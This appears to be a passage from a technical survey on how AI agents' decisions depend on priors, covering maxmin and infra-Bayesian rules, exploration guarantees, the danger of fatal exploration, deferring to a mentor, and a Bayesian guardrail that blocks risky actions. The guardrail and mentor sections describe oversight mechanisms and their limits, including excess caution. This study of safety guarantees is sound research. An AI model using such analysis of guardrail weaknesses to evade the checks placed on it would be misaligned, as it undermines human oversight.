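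Maxmin also discourages experimentation. In the earlier two-armed example, with a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unknown arm was worthwhile if its probability of being good was above 0.091. A maxmin agent whose set of priors puts that probability between 0.05 and 0.3 values the trial at its worst case, 0.4775. This is less than the value of the safe arm, so the agent stays with the safe arm forever. A Bayesian whose prior is the midpoint, 0.175, would try the unknown arm immediately.

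If the agent updates every prior in the set separately, it may also abandon its own plans. Suppose the agent hasn't seen the result of a fair coin toss, and the probability of an unrelated event E ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the priors in the set. The agent can take 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 on heads. It plans to bet, because heads has a probability of 0.5 under every prior. Before choosing, it learns whether the coin "matches" E, meaning heads if E happened and tails if it didn't. After a match, the probability of heads equals the probability of E, so it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the range is the same after a mismatch. The bet's lowest expected payoff is now 0.1, so the agent takes the 0.4. It can foresee this reversal, and would pay up to 0.1 not to receive the information.

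### Infra-Bayesianism

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presents a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel that avoids this reversal. After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps two numbers for each prior: the probability of that observation, and the utility it expected from its plan if it had observed something else. In the coin example, sticking to the bet after a match has a total value of 0.5 under every prior. If the agent switches to the certain 0.4, the total is 0.5 × 0.4 from a match plus 0.5 × (1 − P(E)) from a mismatch, which is only 0.25 if P(E) is 0.9. The agent therefore keeps the bet. A drawback is that its choice depends on outcomes that it already knows did not happen.

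According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory's main purpose is to handle a true environment outside the agent's hypothesis class. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of distributions, such as every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are 0. If a process too complicated for the agent to model produces the odd-numbered bits, an ordinary prior may give the truth zero weight, but this set still contains it. The agent can then get whatever reward the pattern in the even bits guarantees. It has no guarantee about the odd bits, and no guarantee at all if every set it considers excludes the truth. The agent also still needs a prior over the sets.

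In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), Kosoy applies the idea to bandits. Each arm has an unknown set of distributions, and an adversary picks from that set at every step. The agent's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best it could guarantee against the adversary. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies how much computation such problems need. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in the worst case. These agents maximize worst-case reward, so they may still do worse on average.

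### Exploring more than the prior recommends

A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, its value approaches the best value achievable from the agent's current position. No Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, because of the "good enough effect", but some agents that add exploration are.

One way to make actions depend less on the prior is to use BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013. At each step, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, BayesExp calculates the most information it could expect to gain by exploring. If this exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, it explores for one effective horizon. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. Its average shortfall per step goes to zero with probability 1 if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

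Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version of Thompson sampling that follows each sampled environment's best policy for one effective horizon before drawing again. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy goes to zero in every environment with positive prior weight. The true environment's posterior weight never goes to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and getting chances to learn what the best policy does. If the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions, its average regret per step goes to zero as well.

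These guarantees hold for every prior that includes the truth, but they give no convergence rate, and Leike and colleagues think one is probably impossible for such large classes. The prior still determines how long the agent takes to learn. The table uses the two-armed example again, and assumes that BayesExp's threshold at step t is 1/√t and that each Thompson draw lasts 44 steps, which carry 99% of the weight when the discount factor is 0.9.

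| Prior probability that the unknown arm is good | Bayes-optimal agent's first trial | BayesExp's first trial | Thompson sampling's average wait if the arm is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.092 | Step 1 | Step 1 | 430 steps |
| 0.090 | Never | Step 11 | 440 steps |
| 0.01 | Never | Step 319 | 4,400 steps |
| 0.0001 | Never | About step 960,000 | 440,000 steps |

The extra exploration turns a permanent difference between the first two rows into a delay of ten steps. But those ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so if the arm is good, BayesExp's value is only 0.67 when it starts at 0.090, compared with 1 when it starts at 0.092.

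BayesExp can also overcome a dogmatic prior. If the threatened punishment has a weight of 0.99, BayesExp with the same threshold still departs from its policy at step 319 and finds out whether the threat is real. But by its own estimate, departing has a 99% chance of ending its rewards forever.

Exploration can be wasteful even where it isn't dangerous. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward slightly less than 1, say 0.99. One of 1,000 other arms gives a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a uniform prior, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm, and over 1,000 steps it gets 10 less reward than if it had always pulled the best arm. A Thompson sampler that resamples at every step tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, so it gets about 500 less.

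*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. For bounded horizons, this guarantees that the shortfall itself goes to zero with probability 1, which neither BayesExp nor Thompson sampling guarantees.

### When exploration is fatal

Asymptotic optimality is a poor standard where mistakes are permanent. Once an agent falls into a trap, every action is equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it leads to high reward.

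Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem that makes this worry precise. They assume that the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever. If its policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. This includes the agent's destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or eventually becomes unable to destroy itself. A capable agent in the real world would have to be severely incapacitated to be unable to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for the kind of guarantee BayesExp has.

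The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it jumps off a ledge five times and then stops. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth jump. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must jump again. If each jump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is about 0.00005.

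They conclude that it seems reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring when it no longer expects the benefits to outweigh the risk. The theorem depends on the guarantee covering every computable environment, so an agent that could rule out most of them would not have to try everything, but it would have to rely on the prior again to rule them out.

### Deferring to a mentor

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments of its own by letting someone else choose the exploratory actions. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which follows its Bayes-optimal policy most of the time but sometimes defers to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. If its effective horizon is bounded, its value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. The mentor doesn't need to be an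 expert but does need to avoid the dangers that matter.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with a maxmin rule. The agent collects environments, most probable first, until their total posterior weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value among them. It also samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and defers to the mentor if the mentor's value in that sample is sufficiently higher than this worst-case value, or if the worst-case value is zero. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring.

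It has a safety guarantee too. Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as a kind of accident that nobody thought to describe to the agent. The environments in the agent's class must be complex enough to detect E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where μ_E is an environment that copies the true one until E happens and then pays nothing forever. This is the same kind of threat that a dogmatic prior exploits. Here it protects the agent, because as long as μ_E is among the environments it considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero.

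The guarantee therefore depends on the prior weight of μ_E, which is some fraction of the weight of the truth. If w(μ_E) is 0.00001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. If the weight is a thousand times smaller, 1 − β must be as well. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the posterior as the new prior, which could greatly raise the weight of the truth. The weight of μ_E would rise in the same proportion, as long as E doesn't happen.

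Pessimism can also make the agent more sensitive to its prior. Suppose β is 0.95, and entering a door yields a utility of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, while staying yields 0.5 in both. If the good environment has a weight of 0.951, the agent considers only that environment and enters. At 0.949 it considers both, so it stays unless the mentor decides otherwise. Staying then loses 0.449 in expected utility compared with entering, which is over a hundred times the 2·TV bound of 0.004 on a Bayesian's loss from the same 0.002 error in its prior.

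Cohen and Hutter give no tractable algorithm for large classes of environments and no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. They also show that the agent doesn't become a copy of the mentor as β approaches 1. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields more reward, the agent learns to favor that action for any β.

### Bounds on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail that blocks an AI system's riskier actions. The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm is too high under any theory that is still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more probable theories.

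For example, suppose three theories have weights of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and give an action chances of 1%, 2% and 60% of causing harm. The weighted average is about 1.2%. With α = 0.01, the third theory doesn't count, so the bound is 2%. With α = 0.0005, it counts, and the bound is 60%. A guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true theory's prior weight is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00005.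 We can't check that α is small enough, because nobody knows the true theory's prior weight.

One experiment tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that "explodes" if a reward is too high, which ends the episode. The agent started with a uniform prior over 1,024 possible reward vectors. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm. In this problem, the guarantee doesn't hold for α above about 0.001, and the agent earned little reward when α was low enough for it to hold.

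More data doesn't always eliminate the excess caution. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They list limiting this caution as an open problem, along with estimating the posterior efficiently and correcting for errors in the estimate.

The guarantees for BayesExp, Thompson sampling, mentors and harm bounds assume that the truth has positive prior weight. Meulemans and colleagues extend AIXI's hypothesis class so that this holds even when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Harm bounds and pessimism also depend on how large that weight is, because the permitted α or 1 − β shrinks in proportion to it.

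### Checking the margin before acting

An agent can also keep its prior and decision rule but check, before acting, how easily a change in the prior would change its decision. It computes the margin and the nearest prior that would make another action best, for example with Jansen and Schollmeyer's robustness radius. If it could reasonably have held that prior, it looks for more evidence or asks for help.

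The doctor's problem shows how well this can work. After one positive test, a prior of 0.010 led to no treatment and a prior of 0.011 led to treatment. Now suppose the doctor can order a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors, at a cost of 0.02 in utility. The options have these expected utilities at a posterior p:

- not treating: 1 − 0.7p
- treating: 0.9 − 0.1p
- testing again and following the result: 0.975 − 0.22p

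Testing again is best for any posterior between 0.052 and 0.625, which corresponds to a prior between about 0.003 and 0.08. Every doctor in this range orders the second test, treats if it is positive and doesn't treat if it is negative. The two original doctors now follow the same plan, and a small change in either doctor's prior would not change it.

At a posterior of 0.161, the expected utilities of treating and not treating differ by only 0.003, but the second test adds about 0.05 even after subtracting its cost. Evidence is often most valuable near a tie, because that is where it is most likely to change the decision.

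However, a small margin alone is a poor reason to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier agents that ask when the values of their best and worst actions are close. Such an agent may ask about choices that make no difference, such as which of two identical drugs to use. It can identify these choices by comparing the actions under each hypothesis separately. Treating and not treating differ in value by 0.5 if the patient has the condition, but the two drugs have equal value under every hypothesis.

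New ties appear at the edges of the range, at priors of about 0.003 and 0.08, where the doctor is indifferent between testing again and deciding immediately. The check also can't reveal an error that the agent's hypotheses leave out. If the same healthy people always test positive, a second positive result is no evidence, and the doctor's posterior should stay at 0.161. A doctor who assumes independent errors will instead raise it to 0.78 and treat.
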